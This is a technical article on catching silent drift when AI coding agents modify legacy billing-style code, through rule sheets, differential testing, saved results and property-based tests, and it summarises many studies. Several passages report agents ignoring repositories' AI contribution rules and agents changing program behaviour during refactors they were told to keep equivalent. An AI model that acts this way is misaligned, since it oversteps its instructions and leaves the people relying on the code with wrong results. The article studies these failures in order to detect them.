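| Time zone: a payment counts on its New York date | Paid on 5 February at 23:30 in New York, already 6 February in UTC: 5 days late | No |
| Day count: actual days over 365 | Paid on 31 March: 59 days, $118.00 | No |
| Grace period: free up to and including day 5, then interest from the due date | 5 days late: $0.00. 6 days late: $12.00 | No |
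| Rounding: nearest cent, half cents to even | $100.50 paid 50 days late: $1.005 becomes $1.00 | No |
| Invariant: line amounts add up to the total | Every case | No |
| Payments: a single payment settles the debt | New case: $4,000.00 on 2 March and $6,000.00 on 31 March, $94.80 | Yes, by splitting the period at each payment |

A full sheet would also list where each rule is in the code and who confirmed it. The protected rules limit how the agent can build the new feature. For example, it has to round each line before adding the lines up, because rounding the lines and the total separately could break the invariant.

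### Written rules and working code

Writing a rule down does not ensure that the code will follow it. Ahmed and Galib tested this on eight synthetic legacy programs, seven from telecommunications and one from banking. The programs contained 106 rules, 42 (40%) of them implicit.

In one system, a language model first extracts the rules and arranges them in a "behavioral specification graph". Each node records an operation, such as validating an order, along with the conditions that must hold before and after it and the correct response to an error. Arrows show how one operation leads to the next. The model then writes a new Python program from the graph, tests it and corrects it up to three times.

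With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the graph captured 92.3% of the rules, but the finished code passed only 23.0% of the tests, each of which checked one rule. The graph helped this model, which scored 12.4% when it received the old program in a single prompt. Two stronger models did better with the single prompt:

| Model | Single prompt | Graph and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.4% | 23.0% |
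| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 16.0% | 7.8% |

The gap between 92.3% and 23.0% overstates how often the model ignored a rule it had written down. Some of the generated programs did not run, and others implemented the separate checks without connecting them properly. The models also wrote each program from scratch in a new language, whereas an agent editing code leaves most of it in place.

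In a billing-dispute scenario, GPT-4o-mini's code passed 75.8% of the tests without the correction rounds and 12.1% with them. The corrections fixed two rules and broke seven others, which makes this result closer than the others to drift during an edit.

Agents also disregard written instructions in ordinary repositories, and sometimes never read them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents working on projects with AI contribution policies opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted a ban on AI contributions word for word, three of the agents never refused the task, and GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time. Leaving a day count alone is a much smaller demand than refusing a whole task, so agents probably disregard a rule sheet less often than these figures suggest.

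*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) covers a broader range of repository policies. The best model complied with 63.8% of them when it had to rely on the repository's own files and 71.2% when it received the policies directly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied 6,541 real agent commits in projects with instruction files. The agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

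These studies mostly cover how to work on a project rather than domain rules such as how to calculate a bill. They still suggest putting the rule sheet in the agent's prompt, instead of relying on the agent to find it, and turning each worked case into a test. A type or a formal proof can enforce some rules more strongly.

### Turning corrections into rules

The rule sheet leaves open how the grace period applies to partial payments. Suppose a customer pays $4,000.00 three days late and the remaining $6,000.00 thirty days late. If each payment has its own grace period, the first incurs no charge and the customer owes $36.00. If the grace period applies to the debt as a whole, the customer owes $38.40. An agent may choose either interpretation, and the expert may not notice the ambiguity until a bill looks wrong.

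Castle and Rubeck designed their method for rules that come to light in this way. The team keeps a "sketch", which is a partial description of the rules in prose and code-like notes, and an agent writes the program from it. A correction then goes through these steps:

1. An expert finds a wrong output and supplies the right one, with the reason.
2. If the sketch already contains the rule, the agent only repairs the program. If the rule is missing or mistaken, the case is a "counterexample" to the sketch, and an authorised person decides whether to approve it.
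3. After approval, the agent adds the general rule to the sketch and changes the program to match.
4. An automatic check runs the new case and a selection of earlier ones, and compares the results with the approved outputs. A person or a capable model separately reviews the same results against the sketch.
5. The agent sees the next case only when both checks pass.

In the interest example, the expert might approve $38.40 and the rule that the grace period applies to the whole debt. The team would keep the case as a regression test and record $36.00 as the plausible wrong answer. If a correction conflicts with an existing rule, or it is unclear what the agent may change, the agent must leave the files unchanged and ask.

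Castle and Rubeck demonstrated the method on a small program that recommends cat breeds. In one case, the program suggested a Persian to an owner with an allergy because the breed matched the owner's other preferences. The correction added a rule that the program must exclude unsuitable breeds before ranking the rest. Of 14 prepared cases, 8 exposed a missing or mistaken rule. The researchers then compared three ways of carrying these lessons forward, using GPT-5.4-mini. All three passed the 8 approved cases, but they differed on 21 cases that the model had not seen:

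| What the model worked from | Withheld cases passed |
|---|---|
| The original sketch and the 8 approved examples | 14 of 21 |
| The revised sketch, with the program rebuilt from nothing | 17 of 21 |
| The revised sketch and the existing program | 16 of 21 |

The written rules may have generalised better than the raw examples, but a difference of three cases is weak evidence. The comparison used one model, one order of cases and one run, with prepared answers instead of a live expert. In a separate run, the same model received a complete specification at the start and passed all 21 withheld cases. The method is therefore mainly useful when nobody can write the full specification in advance.

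The sketch can drift too. Reviewers rejected drafts in which the model specified how to handle an empty list of breeds before any approved case covered it. They also restored descriptions of the input format that the model had dropped.

### Tacit knowledge

An expert can't correct an output that nobody looks at, and may not think to mention a rule that seems obvious. Jiang and colleagues use the term "tacit knowledge" for rules and conventions that developers learn by working on a project but never document. They argue that this knowledge tends to surface only during development and is spread across connected pieces of code, and that an agent without it does not detect that anything is missing.

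The PRAXIS system tries to expose such knowledge by having an agent practice on existing functions. It removes a function's body, has the agent rewrite it from a description, and runs both versions on the same inputs. The agent sees any differences and gets up to three rounds to correct them. PRAXIS turns the agent's mistakes into short notes and attaches them to the function and related code. When an agent later opens that code, the notes appear automatically.

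On KoCo-Bench, a set of specialised programming tasks, the notes raised the success rate of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.1% to 32.1%. The rate was 27.5% when the system extracted its notes by reading the code instead of practising, and 28.2% when it retrieved notes by text similarity instead of showing those attached to the code. Two engineers classified 34.7% of 75 sampled notes as business rules, but the projects were mostly AI software, and these rules included constraints on algorithms and conventions for rewarding models during training. The main tasks required agents to write missing functions, so the results do not show whether the notes prevent drift in existing functions.

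The practice step could still help find gaps in a rule sheet. If an agent rewrites the interest function from its description and chooses the 30/360 convention, the description evidently doesn't convey the day count, and the sheet needs a line for it. This only works for rules that the existing code follows. A person has to supply any rule that the code already breaks or that staff apply by hand after the program runs.

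### When the recorded behaviour is wrong

Recording what a program does now may preserve its bugs. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this risk in 145 pull requests to three scientific and data-analysis projects. They planted small faults that each project's own tests missed, then had a language model write regression tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still protected their faults.

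The percentages depend on the planted faults, but the cause applies more widely, because test generators usually discard or rewrite a test that fails on the current code. Agrawal and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It gives tests priority over documentation when the two disagree, so a test that expects buggy behavior could take precedence over a correct document.

A rule sheet can reduce this risk by separating confirmed rules from behaviour that someone has only observed. A characterisation test, which records what the code does now, suits observed behaviour as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the behaviour is right. People can also confirm a rule that is wrong, and Castle and Rubeck warn that if someone approves a wrong answer, the automatic check will enforce the wrong behaviour. Recording who approved a rule and why makes it easier to correct later.

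Suppose the expert reads the customer's contract and finds that interest should be based on a 366-day year in leap years. On $10,000.00 paid 30 days late in 2028, the program charges $60.00, but the contract allows $59.84. The sheet should record both amounts and mark the rule as disputed. The agent adding partial payments should keep the $60.00, and the correction should be a separate request with its own expected results.

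## Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

A rule sheet covers only the rules that someone found. The old program implements the others too, so running it alongside the edited program can expose changes to rules that nobody wrote down. This method, called differential testing, runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and examines every difference in output. Hu, Cadar and Pradel point out in *DiffTestGen* (2026) that researchers have long tested compilers this way, by giving several compilers the same random program and looking for differences in the results.

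The old version serves as the oracle, supplying the expected outputs so that nobody has to work them out in advance. This helps when a language model writes the tests. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between proposing a test's input and determining its expected output. A model that writes an ordinary unit test does both, so if it has misunderstood a rule, the test may enforce the misunderstanding. In a differential test, the model only proposes inputs, and the worst it can do is propose uninformative ones.

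### The steps of a differential test

Suppose the agent has finished adding partial payments to the interest function. A differential test of its patch goes as follows:

1. Build both versions and keep them apart, each with its own files and its own copy of any database.
2. Hold everything else constant: the clock, the time zone, the random seed, the locale (which decides, for example, between a decimal point and a comma) and the replies from outside services.
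3. Choose the inputs.
4. Run both versions on each input and compare the results, the errors and the side effects.
5. Reduce each difference to the simplest input that still shows it, and group the differences that have the same cause.

Hu and colleagues keep the versions apart by building one environment for the code before a pull request and another for the code after it. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) instead puts both versions of a Python function into one program and uses a small neural model to supply any values the function needs from the rest of the project. Each version gets its own copy of every value. Without the copies, if the old version added an item to a list, the new version would receive the longer list, and the results could differ even if the two versions behave the same.

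Some variation between runs remains despite all precautions. DiffTestGen, Hu and colleagues' tool, strips timestamps and similar details from the output, then runs every test again on both versions and discards any test whose result has changed. A simple control is to compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one, since any difference between two runs of the old version is noise.

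A test can find only differences in what it compares. DiffTestGen reports a difference if only one version fails, if both fail with different types of error, or if both finish with different output. ChangeGuard also compares the arguments that a function modified and the calls it made to other functions. This matters for billing code, where a function can return the right interest and still send the wrong amount to the ledger. But 21 of ChangeGuard's 27 false alarms came from edits that harmlessly moved, removed or altered a call.

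For money, the comparison has to be exact. Rounding half up and rounding half to even never differ by more than a cent, so a one-cent tolerance would hide a switch between them. Two results can also look equal but behave differently later. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java function that returned an independent list until a tidy-up made it return a fixed-size view of the program's internal data. The contents were the same, but a caller that tried to add an item would now get an error.

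Reducing and grouping make the results readable. The switch to the 30/360 convention might first show up on a debt of $8,316.47, due on 14 February and paid on 2 July. By trying rounder amounts and shorter periods, a tool or a person could reduce this to a case anyone can check by hand, a debt of $10,000.00 due on 31 January and paid six days late. The old version charges $12.00 for it and the new one charges $12.17.

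The comparison also tends to produce many differences. In the larger of its two datasets, DiffTestGen produced 4,189 tests that exposed a difference across 350 pull requests, or about 12 each. A common difference can hide a rare one. If the patch that introduced 30/360 had also changed `<=` to `<` in the grace period, the few customers who paid exactly 5 days late would be hard to find among hundreds of others whose interest had changed. Sorting by the kind of change would separate them, because only their charge went from zero to a positive amount. It also makes sense to repeat the comparison after the agent has fixed the common difference.

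### How many random inputs it takes

If a fraction *p* of inputs reveals a change, the chance that *n* independent random inputs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The value of *p* depends on how the inputs are chosen. For the interest function, we assume a single payment at a yearly rate of 7.30%, with every delay from 1 to 365 days equally likely and every principal from one cent to $10,000.00 equally likely.

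On a debt of $10,000.00, the switch to 30/360 changes the charge for at least 355 of the 365 delays. The two conventions can agree only during the five free days and when the delay is a multiple of 73 days. For example, 1 April to 13 June is 73 actual days, or 72 days under 30/360, and both are exactly a fifth of a year.

Changing `<=` to `<` affects only payments that are exactly 5 days late, so *p* is 1 in 365. (This ignores debts of up to $5.00, on which five days' interest rounds to nothing.)

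A yearly rate of 7.30% is 0.02% a day, so the interest in cents is the principal in cents times the days late, divided by 5,000. The rounding change matters only when the result is an even number of cents plus exactly half a cent, because rounding half up and rounding half to even otherwise agree. That happens when the principal in cents times the days late ends in the digits 2500. Leaving out the free days, this is true of 1,732 in every 3.65 million combinations of principal and days late, or 1 in 2,107.

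| Change | Inputs that reveal it | Chance in 100 inputs | Chance in 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/360 instead of actual days over 365 (on $10,000.00) | at least 355 in 365 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| `<` instead of `<=` in the grace period | 1 in 365 | 24% | 99.6% |
| Half up instead of half to even | 1 in 2,107 | 5% | 61% |

These chances depend heavily on the assumptions. If every debt is a whole number of dollars, the rounding change shows up on 1 input in 79, and 100 inputs have a 72% chance of revealing it. If a generator picks the due date and the payment date independently from a 100-year range, about 1 input in 36,500 is exactly 5 days late, and 2,000 inputs have about a 5% chance of revealing the grace-period change. The number of random inputs tested therefore means little without a description of the generator.

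A few chosen inputs solve the problem. Payments 4, 5 and 6 days late always reveal the change to `<`, and the rule sheet's case of $100.50 paid 50 days late always reveals the rounding change, because 10,050 × 50 = 502,500, which ends in 2500.

ChangeGuard's results also suggest that additional random runs eventually reveal few new differences. The tool compares the two versions of a function up to 300 times with different values. The first run showed a difference for 76 of 299 code changes, while the last 100 runs revealed a difference for only one more. Some changes affect nearly everything a function does, while others show up only with a particular value that random choice is unlikely to supply.

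### Where the inputs come from

The rule sheet and the code are both good sources of boundary inputs. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) have a model propose values near the boundary of each condition in the code, along with empty and single-item lists. ChangeGuard collects every number and piece of text that appears in either version of the function and tries them as inputs.

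Either method may miss some of the changes in the example. The 5 in the interest function is a number of days, but the function's inputs are dates, so a tool has to find two dates five days apart. The half-cent boundary follows from the rate, the day count and the rounding rule together, and no number in the code marks it.

Production replay runs both versions on recorded real cases, such as every late payment from the past year. The records contain combinations that testers might not think of, and replaying them shows how many customers a change would affect and by how much. They may also cover some boundaries better than random dates do, since customers who know about a grace period have a reason to pay on its last day. But a year of records misses cases that didn't occur that year. Records from 2026 include no leap day, and a contract type with three customers may have had no late payments.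 The test must also use stand-ins for anything that would email a customer or move money, and the records may contain personal data.

Fuzzing generates many inputs automatically, but producing valid ones is difficult because random bytes rarely form a date or an invoice. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has a language model write a small program that turns random bytes into valid inputs. The tool tries this generator on 100 random byte strings and returns it to the model for repair if it crashes or if the old program rejects its inputs. A fuzzer then varies the bytes, favouring inputs that reach new parts of either version, until it has tried 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds have passed.

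The generators work well, since only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the old program fail. But this is also a weakness for catching drift, because an agent's edit may change what happens when a customer record has no rate. A generator that produces only acceptable records will not test that, so invalid inputs need a separate run.

Other tools target the changed lines. DiffTestGen gives a model the patch and, if the changed function is internal, a public function that leads to it. It runs the model's tests, marks the changed lines they missed, and asks the model for more until the tests reach every changed line or stop making progress. In one pull request to the machine-learning library Keras, one added line converted images to another number format. Tests from an earlier tool, Testora, never reached that line because they couldn't import the right module, but DiffTestGen's tests reached it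 and exposed the difference.

However, a test can reach a changed line without revealing the change. Any payment reaches the line that compares the delay with the grace period, so DiffTestGen could have covered every changed line without trying day 5, unless the model noticed the edited comparison and chose day 5 itself.

The information given to a model also affects which inputs it proposes. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, tested 72 code changes in programs such as JavaScript interpreters and XML parsers. Their tool, Cleverest, gives a model the patch and the developer's description of it. In under two minutes on average, it found as many bugs as a leading fuzzer found in 24 hours, and using its inputs as starting points for fuzzing doubled the number of bugs found. It still did well with the description alone, provided the description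 was informative. That result is less reassuring for silent drift, because the description leaves out the change of interest. A model that reads only "add partial payments" will probably propose inputs with partial payments, so it should see the patch as well.

### Comparing only protected behaviour

A requested change also produces differences, and the comparison has to allow for those without excusing any others. Kachroo and colleagues suggest writing down the scope of a comparison in four parts: which inputs count, which results to compare and how, what to assume about files, clocks and other services, and how long to let each version run. Whoever runs the test should settle these before it starts, because narrowing the scope afterwards makes it too easy to explain away an unwelcome difference.

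For the request to add partial payments, the relevant test cases are those where the customer pays everything at once. The old function takes one payment date and the new one takes a list of payments, so the test needs a small adapter that turns a single payment into a list of one. The old and new results must match to the cent in every case.

Renamed functions need something similar, because a test that calls the old name will not run on the new version. SemaDiff tests such changes through unchanged code that calls the changed function. If no suitable caller exists, a language model writes one. Tests of the generated callers exposed a difference in about 98% of the commits (saved sets of changes) where SemaDiff found one, while tests of the projects' own callers did so in only about 15%.

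Some requests change the result for inputs the old function already handled. Suppose the request is to extend the grace period from 5 days to 7. On a $10,000.00 debt, the charge should fall from $12.00 to nothing on day 6 and from $14.00 to nothing on day 7, and every other charge should stay the same. The test should check the charges for days 6 and 7 against the new rule and those for all other days against the old version. If the test left out short delays, it would miss an agent's edit that also made day 8 free.

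*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) has the opposite aim. To protect new features from later damage, it has an agent write tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. With GPT-5-mini, the agent succeeded for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%). The agent treats the new code as the specification. This works if the patch is correct, but if the patch has switched to 30/360, the new test might require a charge of $121.67 and so protect the drift. A reviewer could still use the tests as a list of what the patch changed.

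### When the old version can no longer run

Characterisation tests can replace running the old version alongside the new one. Before the edit, someone runs the old program on a chosen set of inputs and saves the results. Later test runs compare the new program's results with the saved ones. This is the only option once the operating system or database that the old program needs is gone. It is also convenient when the old program takes hours to run, or when the check should stay in the test suite long after the old code is gone.

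The drawback of saved results is that they cover only a fixed set of inputs. If someone later asks about a debt due on 29 February, a live old version can compute the old charge, but a file of saved results can't supply it unless it already includes that case. So it is worth saving far more cases than seem necessary, including all the boundary inputs, along with the time zone and other settings in force. The agent should not be able to edit the file.

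Randoop, for example, automatically generates Java tests that capture what the code does now. Ayub and colleagues tried it as a replacement for the language model that writes SemaDiff's tests. Randoop produced tests for only 100 of 183 commits, and on those, its tests covered about half as much of the changed code as the model's tests did.

If the old version cannot run and nobody saved its results, a language model can predict them from the source code. Kachroo and colleagues give each version to a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6, which predicts the result for a given input without seeing the other version. They tested this on 1,200 pairs of short Python programs from EquiBench, which labels each pair as equivalent or not. The system's answer differed from the label for 230 pairs, and running the programs showed that the label was wrong for 216 of them. The system was therefore reliable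 when it disagreed with a label in this set, but the test does not measure how many differences it missed.

### What these comparisons have found

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses fuzzing to measure how often models change a program's behaviour when asked not to. Six models simplified or sped up Python programs from three collections of programming exercises, with instructions to return the code unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. The researchers removed rewrites that timed out or failed to compile, which left 3,538 of 4,368. They ran each remaining rewrite and its original on the same 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

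Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different result on at least one input. Simplifying code was no safer than speeding it up. Of the 933 rewrites that differed, 202 (about 22%) passed all the tests that came with the exercises. Those 202 make up nearly 6% of all the rewrites analysed.

These rates are out of date. The study is from February 2026, but most of the models were already old, and GPT-4o, which did best, came out in 2024. ChangeGuard's results for GPT-4 are similar. It flagged 143 of 258 refactorings. The researchers checked 30 of those by hand and found that 16 had changed behaviour, which suggests that roughly 30% of all the refactorings did.

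In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked six recent agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to make 60 programs run faster without changing anything a caller could observe. Each agent tried each program three times. The researchers compared each result with the original program on hidden inputs, checking output, errors and exit codes.

In 774 of 1,080 attempts (72%), the new version matched the original on every check. The rate ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It averaged 86.5% when the agents edited existing code and 32.6% when they rewrote a whole package in another language. Some failures were very small. One agent's rewrite of a program for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke a few obscure rules about subnet masks.

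Recent agents still change behaviour in a sizeable share of rewrites, even when the request forbids it. The figures can't be compared fairly with those for the older models, which worked on much smaller programs. They are also weak evidence about everyday edits, because making a program faster often means redesigning it. They don't measure the rate of silent drift either, because the study did not record whether the agents mentioned the changes.

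### How much the tools miss

Gröninger and colleagues labelled 224 real code changes from ten Python projects by hand. ChangeGuard flagged 91 of the 131 that changed behaviour (69.5%) and raised 27 false alarms among the 93 that did not. The projects' own regression tests caught only 10 of the 131 (7.6%). That comparison is a little unfair, because only 39 of the 131 had usable test results, and the tests caught 10 of those 39.

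One of the changes ChangeGuard flagged came from Scrapy, a tool for collecting data from websites. A developer "simplified" the line that sets how many times the program retries a failed request. After that, the program treated a limit of 0 as unset and used its default instead, which is the same mistake as `contract.grace_days or 5`. Scrapy's developers noticed the mistake several days later.

SemaDiff raised no false alarms on its 183 Java commits but found only 53 of the 95 that changed behaviour. When it reported no difference, it was right about 69% of the time. Asking ChatGPT whether a commit changed behaviour, without running any code, gave the right answer more often overall (86%, compared with 76% for SemaDiff). However, more than 15% of the changes ChatGPT reported were not real, and a model's opinion doesn't include an input that demonstrates the change.

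DIFUZZI appears to do much better. It caught every behaviour change caused by a single planted fault and 92% of those in independently written versions of a program. But two programs counted as different only if they gave different results on the exercise's own tests. The figures therefore leave out differences too rare for those tests to reveal, which matter most here.

DiffTestGen exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests to four Python projects. Most pull requests are supposed to change something, so this is not a rate of mistakes. Hu and colleagues examined 70 pull requests in which only their tool had found a difference. A language model classified seven as containing an unintended change, and the researchers confirmed five of these as real bugs. The developers had already found and fixed two of the five.

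### Agreement and equivalence

Two versions can match on every input tested and still not be equivalent. We can use the formula for the detection probability to estimate how often they might differ. If 2,000 random inputs reveal no difference, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 670 inputs of that kind would reveal one. A company that sends 100,000 bills a month could still get nearly 150 of them wrong. This estimate holds only if the test inputs resemble the real bills.

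The comparison also covers only the results it records. DIFUZZI does not yet compare changes to files or to the program's shared data, and a test that makes one call at a time can miss an error that builds up over a year of payments.

A differential test treats the old version's behavior as correct, including its bugs. It will therefore flag an edit that quietly corrects the leap-year error from the rule sheet, but it cannot reveal the error if both versions share it.

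## Property-based tests for rules, units and dates

Comparing versions does not help check the $94.80 charge for partial payments, because the old interest function gave no result for that customer. But some rules must hold whatever the correct charge is. For instance, the line amounts must add up to the total, and a customer who pays a day later must not owe less. A property-based test encodes such a rule and uses a tool to search for inputs that break it. It needs no old version or list of expected amounts, so it can also expose an error that both versions share.

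### How a property-based test works

A property-based test has a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property, which says what must be true of every input and its output. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) write the claim under test as

for every *x* in *X*: if *pre*(*x*), then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the program, *X* is the set of possible inputs, *pre* picks out the valid ones and *P* is the property. No tool can try every input, so the test samples some. Hypothesis, the usual Python library for this, draws 100 by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis "shrinks" it by looking for a simpler input that still fails.

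This test checks that each further day after the grace period raises the interest:

```python
DUE = date(2026, 1, 31)

def charge(cents, days_late):
    return late_interest(cents, 730, DUE, DUE + timedelta(days=days_late))

@given(st.integers(1, 1_000_000), st.integers(6, 370))
def test_each_day_costs_more(cents, days_late):
    assert charge(cents, days_late + 1) > charge(cents, days_late)
```

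The two generators in the `@given` line draw a principal between one cent and $10,000.00 and a delay between 6 and 370 days.

The old function is correct, but it sometimes fails this test. On a debt of $10.00, a day's interest is a fifth of a cent, so six days (1.2 cents) and seven days (1.4 cents) both round to one cent. The rounding rule allows this, so the failure is a false alarm. If every principal is equally likely, about 1 input in 400 fails this way, and a run of 100 inputs has a 22% chance of including one. Developers soon learn to ignore a test that gives false alarms this often.

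Changing the first generator to `st.integers(10_000, 1_000_000)` fixes this by drawing principals of at least $100.00. At 7.30%, each day then adds at least 2 cents of interest, which rounding can't hide. A much lower rate would need larger principals.

Now suppose the agent has switched the function to the 30/360 convention. One day in every 31-day month then adds nothing, so with this due date, a payment on the 31st costs the same as one on the 30th. The delays cover a full year of payment dates, so 7 of the 365 pairs of neighbouring days break the property. A test with 100 inputs has an 86% chance of including at least one of those pairs, and a test with 1,000 inputs is practically certain to fail.

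The exact wording matters. A test of the similar-sounding rule "a further day never lowers the interest" would pass every time, because 30/360 satisfies it.

The first failing input might be a debt of $8,316.47 paid 272 days late. Shrinking lowers both numbers for as long as the test keeps failing. The simplest failing input is a debt of $100.00 paid 58 days late, on 30 March. The charge is $1.22 whether the debt is paid that day or on 31 March. Anyone who sees those two dates has a good chance of guessing the cause. Shrinking may instead stop at a later month, because the failing delays are at least 31 days apart and every delay between them passes.

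### Properties for domain logic

Some kinds of property recur in billing and similar code. Each can reveal some changes and misses others:

| Property | Example | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of totals | The line amounts add up to the total | Rounding the tax once per invoice instead of once per line | Every line 3% too high |
| Monotonicity | Each further day after the grace period raises the interest | 30/360 | `<` for `<=` in the grace period |
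| Additivity over time | The interest for two adjoining periods equals the interest for the whole, within a cent | 30/360 | Dollars passed as cents |
| Scaling | Doubling the principal doubles the interest, within a cent | A new minimum charge | Dollars passed as cents |
| Shift | Moving both dates by the same number of days leaves the interest unchanged | 30/360 | Rounding half up |
| Bounds | A payment up to 5 days late costs nothing | `<` for `<=` in the grace period | 30/360 |
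| Round trip | An amount written to the ledger and read back is unchanged | A file format that drops the cents | The same wrong unit in both directions |

Monotonicity, additivity, scaling and shift are metamorphic relations. They relate the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs differ in a known way, so nobody has to know the right output for any run.

A scaling test, which checks that doubling the principal doubles the interest, misses the unit error. Suppose an edit makes the billing code pass dollars to the interest function, which expects cents. A customer who pays $10,000.00 on 31 March then owes $1.18 in interest instead of $118.00, and one who pays $20,000.00 owes $2.36. The interest still doubles with the principal, so the test passes. It also passes with any other error that multiplies every charge by a constant.

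A bound on the charge catches this error. At 7.30%, a payment 30 days late costs 0.6% of the debt, so a test could require the charge to be between 0.5% and 0.7%. The wrong unit produces a charge of 0.006%, which would fail. The test has to call the billing code, not just the interest function, because the interest function has not changed.

Additivity exposes the 30/360 convention when tested on the partial payments in the original request. The convention counts 32 days from 31 January to 2 March and 29 days from 2 March to 31 March, a total of 61, but it counts only 60 days when the whole period is calculated at once. This property applies to the code that accrues interest, before the grace period is taken into account. Otherwise, a short second period would accrue no interest and cause a false alarm.

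The shift property is that a payment 30 days late should cost the same whenever the debt fell due. It detects a change to 30/360 much faster than monotonicity does. Under 30/360, a period of 30 calendar days counts as 29 to 32 days, and two such periods chosen at random from an ordinary year have different counts about 55% of the time. Ten pairs of periods are therefore almost certain to expose the change. It seems worth looking for a better property before increasing the number of runs.

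Other drift is rarely exposed by random inputs, whichever natural property is tested. The rule that a customer can cancel until the same clock time on the next day is itself a property, but after the switch to UTC it fails only for orders placed in the day before a clock change, which happens twice a year. If order times are drawn evenly over the year, 100 inputs have a 42% chance of including such an order. A generator that favours the days around clock changes, month ends and leap days would be more likely to catch this kind of drift.

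### Agents that look for properties

Thinking of properties takes knowledge of the program, and an agent can find some of them in its code and documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a prompt with six steps:

1. Identify the target, such as a module or a function.
2. Read its documentation and source code, and the code that calls it.
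3. Propose properties that the code explicitly claims to have.
4. Write Hypothesis tests for them.
5. Run the tests and examine each failure. If it is a false alarm, revise the test.
6. Report the remaining failures as bugs.

The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and filed 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of these, drawn from the 80% that a model rated highest, and judged 28 (56%) valid bugs and 16 (32%) worth reporting to the developers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first (a kappa of 0.31), so the 56% is uncertain. Of the 21 reports that got full marks under a stricter rating scheme, 18 were valid.

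The runs cost $5.56 per report, which the researchers convert to about $10 per valid bug. They apply the sample's 56% validity rate to all 984 reports, but the sample left out the low-rated fifth, so a valid bug probably cost more.

A round-trip test exposed one of the bugs. A function in a library for Amazon's cloud was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks that combine into the original, but it returned the first chunk repeatedly. In NumPy, the agent found that a random number generator sometimes returned negative values for a distribution that should never produce them. The developers of both libraries accepted a fix.

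In a case involving dates, the agent tested whether the `easter()` function in the python-dateutil library always returns a Sunday, and found years for which it does not when the caller asks for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendars, but agreed that it was confusing. The property was sensible, but the agent could not know which convention the developers had chosen. An agent that tests a billing program would face the same difficulty with day counts.

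Naziri and colleagues tried almost the same prompt, this time with Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases, compilers and remote login software. They filed 180 bug reports. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Others had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the rest, the program finished normally with a wrong result, as it does in silent drift.

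One of these bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. In its weekday field, `*/2` means every second day from Sunday, so a job with this setting does not run on Mondays. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in the manual, generated random schedules, and compared the model's times with those printed by cronie's listing tool. For a period starting on a Sunday, the tool also listed midnight on Monday.

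Filtering contributed a lot to the low rejection rate. A model discarded false positives, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate part of the study, they examined 30 of the agent's 627 distinct test failures and judged only 9 to be real faults. A team that ran such an agent on every pull request would have to do this filtering itself.

Both studies looked for existing bugs in well-documented software. Catching drift also requires running each property on the old version. A property that holds for the old version but fails for the new one points to a change. One that fails for both suggests an existing bug or a mistaken property.

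### Inputs that the generator leaves out

In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents write property-based tests from the documentation alone. None of the bugs made the libraries' own tests fail, and random inputs from a generic generator almost never triggered them, so they are a fair stand-in for drift in documented code.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs, 83.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but only 39.3% when the prompt just asked for a failing test and did not mention property-based testing. With that prompt, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Nearly all of the difference came from telling it to use Hypothesis and to cover the whole documentation. A prompt for finding drift should therefore ask for a test of every rule, since one patch can change several.

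Among the sampled misses with the property-based prompt, 62% had a suitable property but a generator that never produced the inputs that would have triggered the bug. Half of these tests drew values from too narrow a range. The other half discarded the necessary inputs with `assume()`, a Hypothesis function that filters out unwanted inputs.

The $100.00 minimum in the interest test carries the same risk. If an edit adds a minimum charge of one dollar to small debts, the repaired test will never generate a debt small enough to reveal the change. One solution is to test small debts separately, using a weaker property such as "a further day never lowers the interest" and an upper bound on the charge.

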